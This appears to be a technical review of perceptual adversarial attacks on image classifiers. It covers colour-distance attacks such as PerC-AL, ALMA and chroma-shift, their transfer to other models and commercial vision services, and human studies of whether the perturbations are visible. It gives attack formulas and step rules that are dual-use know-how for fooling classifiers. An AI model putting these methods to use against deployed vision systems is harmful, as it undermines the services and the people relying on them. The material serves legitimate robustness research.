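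The JPEG result is a little surprising, because an attack that minimises CIEDE2000 puts much of its change into colour, and JPEG usually keeps less detail in colour than in brightness. Apparently the larger RGB changes more than made up for any extra loss from compression, at least at the settings tested.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a defender who knows about these attacks could improve on plain rounding by reducing the bit depth in a perceptual colour space, which would remove changes that people can't see. They left this for future work, along with training classifiers on PerC images and detecting such images.

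### Transfer to other classifiers

For the transfer test, Zhao and colleagues took the untargeted images made for Inception v3 and showed them to three other classifiers, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They counted only the 767 photographs whose originals all four models label correctly. The percentage that caused an error was:

| Classifier and margin | I-FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | PerC-C&W | PerC-AL |
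|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, κ = 20 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| GoogLeNet, κ = 40 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, κ = 20 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| VGG-16, κ = 40 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-152, κ = 20 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-152, κ = 40 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

All of these rates are low. Even at the wider margin, more than 92 per cent of PerC-AL's images fail against each of the other models.

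The gains over RGB attacks are small too. On VGG-16 at κ = 40, PerC-AL's 7.2 per cent is 55 of the 767 images and DDN's 5.7 per cent is 44. A gap of 11 images could easily have arisen by chance if the two attacks had used separate samples of photographs. They used the same photographs, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but the paper contains no significance test. On ResNet-152, PerC-AL and DDN tie at both margins. But PerC-C&W beats the Carlini–Wagner attack in all six comparisons, so there is probably a real but modest advantage.

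This advantage may have nothing to do with colour. I-FGSM doesn't take colour into account, yet it transfers best in every row of the table, and its perturbations are by far the largest. Perhaps any attack would transfer better if it made larger changes. One could test this by enlarging a DDN perturbation until its L2 norm matched PerC-AL's and comparing the two, but Zhao and colleagues didn't do this.

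The paper's results are more favourable to PerC-AL when the attacks are compared by colour difference. At κ = 40 its average C2 is 115, which is less than DDN's 151 at κ = 20. An attacker with a fixed limit on colour difference could therefore use the wider margin with PerC-AL but not with DDN. At these settings, PerC-AL fools VGG-16 on 55 images and DDN on 25, and PerC-AL does about twice as well as DDN on the other two models. It also equals or beats I-FGSM at κ = 20, whose C2 is more than three times as large.

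This comparison is good evidence for colour-based attacks if C2 tracks visibility. Otherwise, it shows only that an attack that minimises C2 gets more transfer per unit of C2.

### ALMA and adversarially trained models

Rony and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set and on three versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training against L2 or L∞ perturbations. The median colour difference each attack needed was:

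| Model | Carlini–Wagner version | PerC-AL | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Trained against L2 | 1.64 | 6.07 | 1.34 |
| Trained against L∞ | 2.05 | 6.12 | 1.46 |
| Geometric mean | 1.39 | 3.42 | 0.63 |

The Carlini–Wagner version is a baseline in the style of PerC-C&W and had up to nine runs of 1,000 iterations. The other two attacks had 1,000 iterations each.

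ALMA's geometric mean is less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner version, mostly because of the ordinary model, where the Carlini–Wagner figure is six times ALMA's. On the adversarially trained models, ALMA's median is only 18 and 29 per cent lower. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, the two attacks are practically equal against adversarially trained models, with medians of 2.08 and 2.12 on one and 1.58 and 1.63 on the other. ALMA's clearest advantage there is speed, but with only 100 iterations it did worse than the Carlini–Wagner version on both models.

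PerC-AL's poor results are at least partly due to the faulty colour function. On the two adversarially trained ImageNet models, increasing the iterations from 100 to 1,000 slightly worsens its median, from 5.87 to 6.07 and from 5.82 to 6.12. Extra iterations shouldn't do that unless the attack is minimising something other than the colour difference.

Adversarial training raises ALMA's median about tenfold, from 0.13 to 1.34 and 1.46 on the two defended models. These models had trained only on RGB perturbations, so the defences also make a colour-based attack much harder. When ALMA minimises the L2 norm instead, its median rises from 0.10 to 0.84 on the model trained against L2 and to 0.54 on the one trained against L∞. Judged by these ratios, protection against colour-based perturbations is at least as strong, although ratios on different distance measures are only loosely comparable. With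 the Carlini–Wagner version of the colour-based attack, the median rises only two- to threefold, mainly because that attack does badly on the ordinary model.

### Why the two papers' distances can't be compared

Rony and colleagues say they use the same accumulated colour difference as Zhao and colleagues, but report far smaller values. Rony and colleagues' L2 results show that the two sets of values can't be on the same scale.

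On the ordinary ResNet-50, the best L2 attack tested has a median L2 norm of 0.09, or about 23 in 8-bit steps. An attack that minimises colour difference has to fool the same model on the same photographs, so its L2 norms can't generally be much smaller. Each of those 23 steps would have to contribute less than 0.006 to give a total colour difference of only 0.13. One step of blue contributes about 0.6 on a middle grey and up to 0.03 on the saturated green patch. A few extremely saturated colours may come close to 0.006, but ordinary photographs don't consist of them.

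The paper gives no explanation. One possible cause is an unusual scale in the conversion from sRGB to CIELAB. Rony and colleagues checked their colour function on Sharma's test pairs, but these start from CIELAB and would not reveal such a problem. If this is the cause, it could also affect how the function weights one colour relative to another.

ALMA's 0.63 shouldn't be compared with any of the C2 values until someone recomputes the distances. It also doesn't mean "imperceptible" on the paper's four-band scale, which applies to pairs of colours. Comparisons between attacks within the paper are safer, since the same function was used to measure them all.

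### PerC-AL as a baseline for other attacks

Later researchers have used PerC-AL as a perceptual baseline for new attacks. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared it with their own attack, SSAH, in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*. SSAH changes an image so that the classifier's internal features for it become less like those of the original and more like those of a very different image. It also penalises changes to low frequencies, which carry the image's broad shapes and smooth areas, so that the perturbation collects in edges and texture.

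They measured the L2 and L∞ norms, the change in low frequencies and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares two sets of images by the mean and spread of their features in an Inception network. They did not measure CIEDE2000. The untargeted results on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, were:

| Attack | FID | L2 | L∞ (0–1 scale) | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 12.14 | 1.51 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
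| PerC-AL | 11.56 | 4.35 | 0.12 | 1.59 |
| SSAH without its frequency penalty | 4.63 | 2.34 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 3.90 | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

SSAH's lead in the last column is weak evidence about visibility, because its penalty is nearly the same quantity as the score in that column. The penalty adds up absolute differences and the score takes the root of summed squares, but both apply to the same low-frequency version of the image. Adding the penalty cuts the low-frequency change by a factor of 17 but FID by only 16 per cent, which gives some idea of how much a score can exaggerate the success of an attack that minimises it.

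The L2 and L∞ columns are unfair to PerC-AL for a different reason. PerC-AL is designed to allow larger RGB changes, so a high norm doesn't mean it has failed.

FID is the fairest of the four measures for comparing PerC-AL with Carlini–Wagner, since neither attack minimises it. PerC-AL scores slightly better on ImageNet, even though its L2 norm is almost three times as large. But it scores worse on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 (9.58 against 8.23) and CIFAR-100 (12.83 against 11.04). FID therefore gives weak support for colour-based attacks on ImageNet photographs and none on the CIFAR images. FID also compares whole sets of images rather than each original with its altered copy, so it doesn't directly measure what people would notice.

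The baselines may not have been set up well. The Carlini–Wagner attack used a confidence margin of 40, which inflates its perturbations. PerC-AL started with a colour step of 0.5, the original setting for targeted attacks, instead of the 0.1 used for untargeted ones. Luo, Lin and colleagues also list an Adam learning rate for PerC-AL, although the published algorithm takes steps of fixed length and doesn't use Adam. PerC-AL's average L2 norm of 4.35 is more than eight times what Zhao and colleagues found for untargeted attacks on Inception v3. The different model may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

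PerC-AL looks even weaker in the tests on defended models. Against a classifier with one form of adversarial training, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.98 to 89.80 per cent, while Carlini–Wagner lowered it to 60.60 and SSAH to 60.43. However, Luo, Lin and colleagues limited all perturbations in this test to 8 steps per channel value. PerC-AL relies on larger RGB changes than this cap allows, and without a cap its largest change on CIFAR-10 averaged about 46 steps. In Rony and colleagues' tests, which had no cap, PerC-AL fooled adversarially trained models on at least 99.8 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

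The same cap applied when Luo, Lin and colleagues tried the attacks on three commercial image-recognition services, using perturbations made for a ResNet-152:

| Attack | Microsoft Azure | Tencent Cloud | Baidu AI Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 13.8% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| PerC-AL | 15.5% | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| SSAH | 18.7% | 38.0% | 36.6% |

PerC-AL transfers slightly better than Carlini–Wagner to Azure and worse to the other two services. The test started with 200 images, but the percentages fit about 123 usable images for Azure and 101 for Baidu. With those totals, PerC-AL succeeds on two more images than Carlini–Wagner on Azure and nine fewer on Baidu. The transfer advantage in the original experiments doesn't reappear here, though there was little reason to expect it with an RGB cap in place.

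*DAASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) describes PerC-AL as a perceptual attack that needs manual tuning, but doesn't include it in its result tables. The paper also presents PerC-AL's colour difference as a plain sum over pixels and as one term in a combined loss. The published algorithm uses the L2 norm and alternates between two losses, so reimplementing PerC-AL from the *DAASH* description would produce a different attack.

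Nafi and colleagues' own method blends the outputs of several RGB attacks and learns the weights from a loss that combines misclassification with SSIM. The perceptual attacks they compare it with all use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Their most relevant finding is that the old Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 98.5 per cent of images against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, with an SSIM of 97.75 out of 100. The three diffusion-based attacks succeeded on 76 to 93 per cent, with SSIM values between 71 and 89. The Carlini–Wagner result is the best of several settings they tried. They conclude that a well-tuned classical attack can still compete, so beating an untuned one is weak evidence that a new perceptual attack is better.

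### Scoring an attack by what it minimises

In each of these comparisons, at least one of the scores is the quantity that the new attack minimises, or nearly so:

| Comparison | What the new attack minimises | Other scores reported |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Accumulated ΔE00 | L2, L∞ |
| Rony and colleagues | Image-level ΔE00 | None for these images |
| Luo, Lin and colleagues | Low-frequency change | L2, L∞, FID |
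| Nafi and colleagues | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS, FID |

Scoring an attack by the distance it minimises is appropriate when the aim is to find out which algorithm minimises that distance best. Rony and colleagues have that aim, so CIEDE2000 is the right score for ALMA. But using the score to argue that the images look better is circular. An optimiser will find whatever changes the formula underrates, including ones that people can easily see. Its score then improves partly because it exploits the formula's errors, which an attack that doesn't use the formula cannot do.

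Optimizing for a measure doesn't always improve an attack's score on it. When Nafi and colleagues replaced SSIM with LPIPS in their loss, the LPIPS score of the resulting images got slightly worse, going from 0.0139 to 0.0155. But when an attack does score much better on the measure it optimizes and only slightly better on others, as SSAH does with its frequency penalty, the smaller gain is the better guide to how much the attack has improved.

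The original PerC-AL experiments report no perceptual score other than C2. A researcher could add others with little effort using Rony's *Adversarial Library* (adv-lib). Version 0.2.8, from June 2026, includes PerC-AL, ALMA, DDN and the Carlini–Wagner attack, as well as functions for SSIM and LPIPS. After checking the colour function and its scale, the researcher could run all four attacks on the same photographs, save the results as 8-bit images, and adjust the confidence margins until the attacks transfer equally often. If the colour-based perturbations still had better SSIM and LPIPS scores than the others, there would be evidence of their advantage beyond CIEDE2000.

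## Simpler colour constraints in CIELAB and in the chroma channels

An attack can account for colour without using CIEDE2000. It can cap each pixel's plain CIELAB distance, ΔE76, which leads to a step that a program can compute directly, or it can leave brightness alone and change only the colour channels. Both methods avoid CIEDE2000's weights and awkward gradients, but each has a drawback.

### A cap on CIELAB distance

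Bassett, Graves and Reilly cap the distance in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*. Their Color-Aware method converts the image to CIELAB and lets each pixel move at most $\alpha$ from its original colour. If $L$ is a loss that falls as the desired error becomes more likely, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta} L(x_{\text{Lab}} + \delta) \ \text{ such that } \ \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \alpha \ \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

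The method then borrows a shortcut from FGSM, the one-step attack on which I-FGSM builds, and replaces the loss with a linear approximation. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at pixel $i$, a small perturbation changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$. Each pixel has its own cap, so each term can be minimised separately. The product $g_i \cdot \delta_i$ is lowest when $\delta_i$ points directly against the gradient and is as long as the cap allows:

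$$\delta_i = -\alpha \, \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}.$$

A pixel with a zero gradient does not change. This step has a plus sign in the paper, which would increase the loss that the formula is meant to minimise, so implementers should check the sign.

FGSM moves every RGB value up or down by the same amount, while the Color-Aware step moves each pixel by the same CIELAB distance, so its RGB changes can vary widely. On the saturated green patch, for example, a cap of 2.2 allows 15 steps of blue but only four or five of green. In the paper's example of a dog on grass, the perturbation of the grass is mostly in red, with some in blue.

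Strictly, the cap applies only to a single step. The tests on ImageNet photographs use five or ten steps, and the paper describes iteration only as feeding each perturbed image back in as the next input. Unless the code also limits the total change, ten steps in the same direction would take a pixel $10\alpha$ from its original colour. A step can also end at a CIELAB colour that sRGB can't represent, and clipping that colour to the valid range changes the distance.

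### The pure-blue example and the gamma step

To show why RGB distance misleads, Bassett and colleagues draw crosses on a pure blue background, each differing from it by 0.2 in one channel on the 0–1 scale. All three changes have the same RGB norm, but they give the CIELAB distances as 3.04, 17.23 and 76.94.

These figures also help to check the colour conversion. The paper's equations go straight from RGB to XYZ with a matrix and omit the gamma step. Recomputing the distances both ways gives:

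| Change to pure blue | Printed | With the gamma step | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red raised by 0.2 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 16.3 |
| Green raised by 0.2 | 17.23 | 17.23 | 70.7 |
| Blue lowered by 0.2 | 76.94 | 22.0 | 10.2 |

The first two figures match only with the gamma step, so the software behind the example evidently applied it, although the equations omit it. The third figure matches neither calculation and is probably an error. If it is replaced with 22.0, the largest difference is about seven times the smallest instead of 25 times, which still supports the argument.

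The match doesn't prove that the attack itself uses the same conversion, so it is worth testing the code's conversion on a middle grey before reusing it.

### Less change in smooth areas

The Edge-Aware method multiplies the cap by a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \alpha w_i, \qquad \delta_i = -\alpha w_i \, \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}.$$

The weights come from a Sobel filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In a perfectly flat area, $w_i$ is zero and the pixel can't change. This is stricter than PerC-AL's texture weight, which penalises changes less in busy areas but still allows them elsewhere.

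An attack that can't change the smooth areas may need larger changes in the rest of the image. In a targeted attack on a photograph of a tank, adding the edge weights made the perturbation more concentrated. The sum of all absolute RGB changes fell from 1,617 to 1,186, while the L2 norm rose from 3.90 to 4.45.

### Success rates and running time

Bassett and colleagues tested the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 labelled correctly. They compared them with FGSM and with L-BFGS, an older attack that adds a squared L2 penalty to the loss. Untargeted attacks ran for five iterations and targeted ones, all aiming for "coffee mug", for ten. The running times are averages for ten iterations:

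| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | CPU time | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 92% | 100% | 3.56 s | 0.52 s |
| FGSM | 100% | 100% | 1.71 s | 0.29 s |
| Color-Aware | 100% | 100% | 1.81 s | 0.35 s |
| Color-and-Edge-Aware | 91% | 91% | 1.83 s | 0.36 s |

The CIELAB conversion adds about 6 per cent to FGSM's running time on the CPU and 21 per cent on the GPU, and the edge weights add almost nothing. These increases are small, but the paper doesn't report the running time of a CIEDE2000 attack, so it doesn't show how much time plain CIELAB saves.

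The success rates are less informative because the methods did not have equal limits. For each method, the researchers chose the $\alpha$ that fooled the classifier most often on the first ten images. The table shows that attacks can be reliable under a CIELAB cap, but it does not rule out that the cap weakens them.

The evidence on visibility is weaker still. Instead of a large study with people, Bassett and colleagues used Neural Image Assessment (NIMA), a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality. They took the absolute change in this score as the perceived difference, and it was smallest for the Color-and-Edge-Aware images. But a picture can change visibly without getting better or worse. This result is also for the combined method, so it can't be credited to the colour constraint alone.

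### Changing colour and leaving brightness alone

A CIELAB cap treats a unit of lightness and a unit of colour as equally visible, however fine the pattern. Bouman (2025), in *Digital Image Processing*, warns against this use of the space. CIELAB works well for the colours of objects, paints and prints, but it does not account for the difference in the eye's sensitivity to fine patterns in brightness and in colour.

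People see fine detail mainly in brightness. The eye senses brightness largely by adding signals from two of its three kinds of cone cell, so most cones contribute to a sharp picture. It senses colour by comparing signals from different kinds of cone, which takes several neighbouring cells, and the cones most sensitive to blue light are sparse. This is why JPEG can keep less detail in colour than in brightness.

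Image formats separate the two with a simple weighted sum. The brightness channel is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

and two chroma channels record how far blue and red differ from it. Programmers call the result YUV or YCbCr, depending on the scaling.

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, use this separation in an attack that moves colours around instead of adding noise:

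1. Convert the image to YUV and set $Y$ aside.
2. Give each pixel a small displacement, horizontal and vertical.
3. Replace the pixel's U and V values with those found at the displaced position, blending the four nearest pixels if it falls between them.
4. Recombine the result with the original $Y$ and convert back to RGB.
5. Compute the classifier's gradient with respect to the displacements, adjust them, and repeat.

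There is no distance penalty and no norm limit. A "subpixel" version keeps each component of the displacement below one pixel by passing it through a tanh function.

Shifting colour within an evenly coloured area has no effect, so chroma-shift's changes are concentrated where colours meet. This spares smooth skies and grey walls, where the PerC attacks have trouble hiding their changes. But at the border between a red coat and a green hedge, a pixel of coat can take on the hedge's chroma. Its ΔE00 may then be well above 10, even if the strip of changed pixels is too thin to notice. A per-pixel colour cap would forbid such a change because it doesn't account for how poorly people see colour changes in thin strips, which chroma-shift relies on.

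Keeping $Y$ fixed doesn't quite keep lightness fixed, because $Y$ is a sum of gamma-encoded values and can be far from perceived lightness for saturated colours. Pure blue has the same $Y$ as a dark grey with RGB values of 29, but their $L^*$ values are 32 and 11. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces* (Aydin and Temizel, 2023), also shifts the colour channels of CIELAB. This keeps $L^*$ constant instead of $Y$, apart from any clipping when the image is converted back to RGB.

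### What chroma-only attacks give up

An attacker who leaves brightness unchanged gives up the changes that classifiers seem most sensitive to. In *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) made ordinary RGB attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the changes in each YCbCr channel. For the weakest FGSM attack on VGG-16, the average change was 6.30 in $Y$, the brightness channel, and about 4.2 in each chroma channel. $Y$ changed most in all 5,000 images.

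The conversion formula alone doesn't explain this. If red, green and blue changed independently and by the same typical amount, the changes in $Y$ and the two chroma channels would be nearly equal, in the ratio 0.67 to 0.62 to 0.66. The attacks must often push all three RGB values in the same direction, which changes brightness more than colour.

However, the exact figures are doubtful. When the FGSM limit doubles, the paper's RGB differences double as expected, but its $Y$ and chroma differences grow by less than a fifth, although they should also double because the conversion is linear. Pestana and colleagues also report that perturbing only $Y$ fools classifiers more often at the same perturbation size, which supports the same conclusion.

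Chroma-shift nevertheless succeeds on most colourful images. On photographs from the 2017 competition set, with Inception v3 as the classifier, the results were:

| Attack | Success | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift, subpixel | 86.8% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Chroma-shift, unrestricted | 96.1% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| stAdv | 98.8% | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.013 | 0.009 |

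DISTS is another distance based on a neural network's features, and stAdv is an earlier attack that displaces whole pixels, brightness included. Confining the displacement to colour cuts LPIPS by more than half. Chroma-shift's lead over Carlini–Wagner is less certain. On CIFAR-10, the subpixel version ties with Carlini–Wagner on both scores, at 0.006 and 0.019, but fails on 11 per cent of the images. Aydin and colleagues also average the scores over successful attacks only, so chroma-shift's averages leave out the images on which it fails, which may well be the hardest, while Carlini–Wagner's include them.

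Human participants also judged whether pairs of images based on ten photographs were the same. They said yes for 87 per cent of identical pairs, 78 per cent of chroma-shifted pairs and 51 per cent of stAdv pairs. Chroma-shift was clearly harder to see than stAdv in this test, but it wasn't always invisible. The test did not include Carlini–Wagner or any attack with a colour-difference limit.

The attack can't work on images without colour. Aydin and colleagues excluded 97 of the 1,000 competition photographs and 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images because they weren't colourful enough. Their success rates therefore don't apply to collections that include such images, and anyone who uses the attack to test robustness should report how many images they excluded.

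An obvious defence is to convert the input to greyscale, which keeps only $Y$ and so removes the perturbation almost completely. However, this lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 93.7 to 86.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6 to 79.5 per cent on the competition photographs. A classifier trained on greyscale images might lose less.

### A colour distance for artworks

Recent papers use CIELAB for different comparisons, so a low "colour distance" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. *Artwork Protection Against Neural Style Transfer Using Locally Adaptive Adversarial Color Attack* (2024), by Guo, Dong and colleagues, presents LAACA, a method that perturbs a painting so that software copies the artist's style badly. They score the colour change with a new measure, the Aesthetic Color Distance Metric.

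The metric counts how many pixels fall into each range of $L^*$, $a^*$ and $b^*$ values. For each coordinate, it then computes the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one histogram into the other. With $F_1(n)$ and $F_2(n)$ as the shares of pixels in the first $n$ of $N$ ranges, this is

$$D = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n=1}^{N} |F_1(n) - F_2(n)|,$$

and the metric adds up the three results.

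Histograms don't record where a colour occurs, so the distance between a painting and a copy with its pixels shuffled would be zero. The ranges are also wide, about 10 units for $L^*$ and 16 for $a^*$ and $b^*$, so a clearly visible change can leave a pixel in the same range.

This suits the metric's purpose, which is to compare palettes. Pairs of pictures with the same style but different content average 0.046, while pairs with the same content but different styles average 0.298. But protected paintings average 0.050 from their originals, about as far apart as two different pictures in one style, and their structural similarity to the originals is only 0.61, where 1 means identical. So a low value can't show that a perturbation is hard to see. LAACA limits its perturbations with an L∞ norm of 80 out of 255 in RGB, not with this metric, and changes only areas of fine detail.

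### Matching a patch to its surroundings

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put a CIELAB constraint on patches for traffic signs. They average the CIELAB colour of the patch, average that of a ring of background, and penalise the ΔE76 between the two averages when it exceeds 12:

$$\max(0, \ \Delta E_{76} - 12).$$

This measures whether the patch blends in with its surroundings rather than how much the sign has changed. Averaging also hides variation, since a patch of red and green spots can have the same mean colour as a plain brown background. Ji and colleagues add separate penalties for extreme values, saturation and mismatched texture.

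The limit of 12 is loose even by their own scale, on which differences from 10 to 49 are clearly noticeable. They credit the scale to a paper on CIEDE2000 but apply it to ΔE76, which can be several times as large as CIEDE2000 for saturated colours such as those on traffic signs.

### Protecting photographs from video generators

*Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) perturbs photographs of people so that image-to-video models can't turn them into convincing fake videos. The method changes $a^*$ and $b^*$ but not $L^*$, then changes the low-frequency part of the image, which carries its broad shapes. Finally, it clips every RGB value to within 16 steps of the original.

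To compare the places where a perturbation can go, they attacked the video model CogVideoX with the same simple objective each time. Lower scores mean better protection:

| Changes made in | Identity match | Frame quality | Video quality | Similarity to the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.582 | 0.624 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| $a^*$ and $b^*$ | 0.672 | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0.833 |
| Low frequencies | 0.633 | 0.576 | 0.641 | 0.802 |
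| $a^*$, $b^*$ and low frequencies | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.610 | 0.781 |

CIELAB changes alone protect less well than RGB changes on all four measures. CIELAB and frequency changes together match RGB changes on identity and outperform them on the other three measures. The largest gains are in frame and video quality, where frequency changes alone also outperform RGB changes.

The weak result for CIELAB alone fits the evidence that classifiers respond more to brightness than to colour, although a video generator is a different kind of model. The limits might also not have been comparable, because Vu and colleagues used 16/255 in both spaces, but a unit of $a^*$ isn't equivalent to a step of RGB. With the full method, raising the CIELAB limit from 8/255 to 32/255 made little difference, so something else, perhaps the final RGB clip, probably limited the perturbation.

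Vu and colleagues argue that changes to $a^*$ and $b^*$ are less perceptible because they don't change brightness. The complete method loses that advantage because its frequency changes can alter brightness. Its SSIM of 0.80 is the lowest of the six protection methods compared, and its LPIPS of 0.200 is third best. Vu and colleagues say that SSIM reflects human perception of colour changes poorly, which is a fair objection but doesn't show that people fail to notice the changes.

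### When ΔE76 is good enough

For small changes, ΔE00 is at most about 1.5 times ΔE76, a ratio it reaches near grey along the green–red axis. A ΔE76 cap of about 0.67 therefore keeps ΔE00 below roughly 1 everywhere, so a cautious limit doesn't require CIEDE2000. The two formulas agree fairly well on greys and muted colours, and on changes that are mostly in lightness.

Plain CIELAB distance is also often enough for choosing which channel to change within a pixel. For the three changes to pure blue, ΔE76 is 3.0, 17.2 and 22.0, and ΔE00 is 1.6, 5.4 and 6.5. The ΔE76 values are about two to three times as large, but the order is the same.

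Choosing CIEDE2000 over ΔE76 matters when an attack has to divide its perturbation between saturated and grey areas. Under a ΔE76 cap of 2, a change along the green–red axis near grey can have a ΔE00 of 3, while a pure chroma change in a colour with a chroma of 100 has a ΔE00 of only 0.36, so the cap is too loose in grey areas and too tight in saturated ones. An attacker who wants large RGB changes, as Zhao and colleagues did, would lose much of the available room for them. The choice also matters for saturated blues, because CIEDE2000's rotation term makes the direction of the change matter.

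How much this matters to people is unknown. Zhao and colleagues compared CIEDE2000 attacks with RGB attacks, and Bassett and colleagues compared CIELAB attacks with RGB attacks, but neither group compared the two colour formulas with each other in tests with human observers.

An evaluator can use ΔE76 in the attack and still report ΔE00 for the finished image, which requires no gradients. It is also possible to bring CIEDE2000's weights into the quick step. For a small change $\delta_i$ to a given colour, $\Delta E_{00}^2$ is approximately $\delta_i^{\top} M_i \delta_i$, where the 3 × 3 matrix $M_i$ contains the weights at that colour. The best step under a cap of $\alpha$ is then

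$$\delta_i = -\alpha \, \frac{M_i^{-1} g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^{\top} M_i^{-1} g_i}}.$$

If $M_i$ is the identity matrix, this is the Color-Aware step. Otherwise, the step is longer in directions where the same change gives a smaller CIEDE2000 difference. A program can compute $M_i$ once per pixel from the original image, but the approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows.

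## Testing with people whether a perturbation is visible

The paper by Zhao, Liu and Larson that introduced the CIEDE2000 attacks reports no study with human observers. It relies on C2 values and example images, but only tests with people can show that the images look less altered.

Researchers have run such tests on other attacks, including two that work mainly by changing colour. The studies below show which changes people notice and how much the result depends on the way the question is asked, but none of them used images from a CIEDE2000 attack.

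### What each kind of test measures

A same-or-different test measures whether people can see a perturbation when they have the original for comparison. Participants look at the original and a second image and say whether the two match. Their answers depend on their eyesight and on how willing they are to say "different" when unsure, which is called response bias. Researchers measure this bias by including pairs of identical images.

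Suppose one observer calls 60 per cent of perturbed pairs and 25 per cent of identical pairs different, while another does so for 40 and 5 per cent. The first observer catches more perturbations but also raises many more false alarms. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical treatment of such answers, combines the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ into one measure of sensitivity:

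$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $z$ turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means the observer can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. The first observer has a $d'$ of 0.93 and the second 1.39, so the second is better at telling them apart. Strictly, same-or-different answers need a slightly different formula, but this one is good enough for comparing conditions within a study.

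A forced-choice test avoids most response bias. Participants see the original with two candidates, an exact copy and the perturbed image, and must pick the one that differs from the original. Guessing gives 50 per cent correct, and 75 per cent is a common threshold for detection. Because one candidate always differs, a participant's reluctance to report a change does not affect the result. Placing the candidates at random cancels out any habit of picking the left-hand image.

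When participants can't see the original, the test measures whether an image arouses suspicion. They see one image at a time and say whether someone has altered it. These tests need unaltered images to establish a false-alarm rate. The proportion of altered images also affects the results, because people who expect many altered images tend to report more of them.

Ratings and rankings record degrees of difference. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar used rankings to build an attack in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019). Their algorithm generates a small population of altered images, asks a person to pick those closest to the original, and then generates new candidates that resemble the chosen ones. It needs around ten such questions to find a misclassified image and uses no distance formula. Salamati and colleagues argue that people are better at stating preferences than at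 giving numbers. They also found that different people's choices agreed well and could differ from an ordering by L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. However, a ranking can't show that the top image's perturbation is invisible, because one image will rank first even if all of them are visibly altered.

### Screens, distance and viewing time

How fine a pattern looks depends on the viewing distance. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) seated participants at about seven times the picture height from a 27-inch monitor. If "picture" means the photograph, which was 299 pixels high, one degree of the visual field covered about 37 pixels. If it means the whole screen, one degree covered more than 130, and most people would be unable to resolve noise that changes from pixel to pixel. Whether a perturbation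 is visible could depend on which height was used, so a study should state the number of pixels per degree.

In online studies, researchers cannot control the viewing distance or the screen. A browser that shrinks an image blends neighbouring pixels and can erase fine noise. An evening mode that removes blue light would make changes to the blue channel harder to see, and these are among the changes that CIEDE2000 attacks favour. Participants' colour vision also affects which changes they can see, and roughly one man in twelve in European populations has some red–green deficiency. Fezza and colleagues screened their participants for it.

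Viewing time varies widely between studies. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. Without the blank screen, the changed pixels would flicker when the second image replaced the first, and attract attention. Aydin and colleagues instead left both images on the screen until the participant answered. Unlimited side-by-side viewing is a harder test for a perturbation to pass than a one-second view of each image.

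### Two colour attacks shown to people

Aydin and colleagues tested chroma-shift by showing 77 people ten photographs, each paired once with itself, once with its chroma-shifted version and once with a version made by stAdv. For each pair, people said whether the right-hand image was the same as the left-hand one or slightly distorted.

Participants also reported a distortion in 13 per cent of the identical pairs. Allowing for these false alarms gives a $d'$ of about 0.4 for chroma-shift and 1.1 for stAdv, so people detected chroma-shift's colour displacement only slightly better than chance. The paper gives a total of 1,860 answers, but 77 people judging 30 pairs each would give 2,310. The published percentages fit 770 answers for each kind of pair, so probably the total is a misprint and the rates are right.

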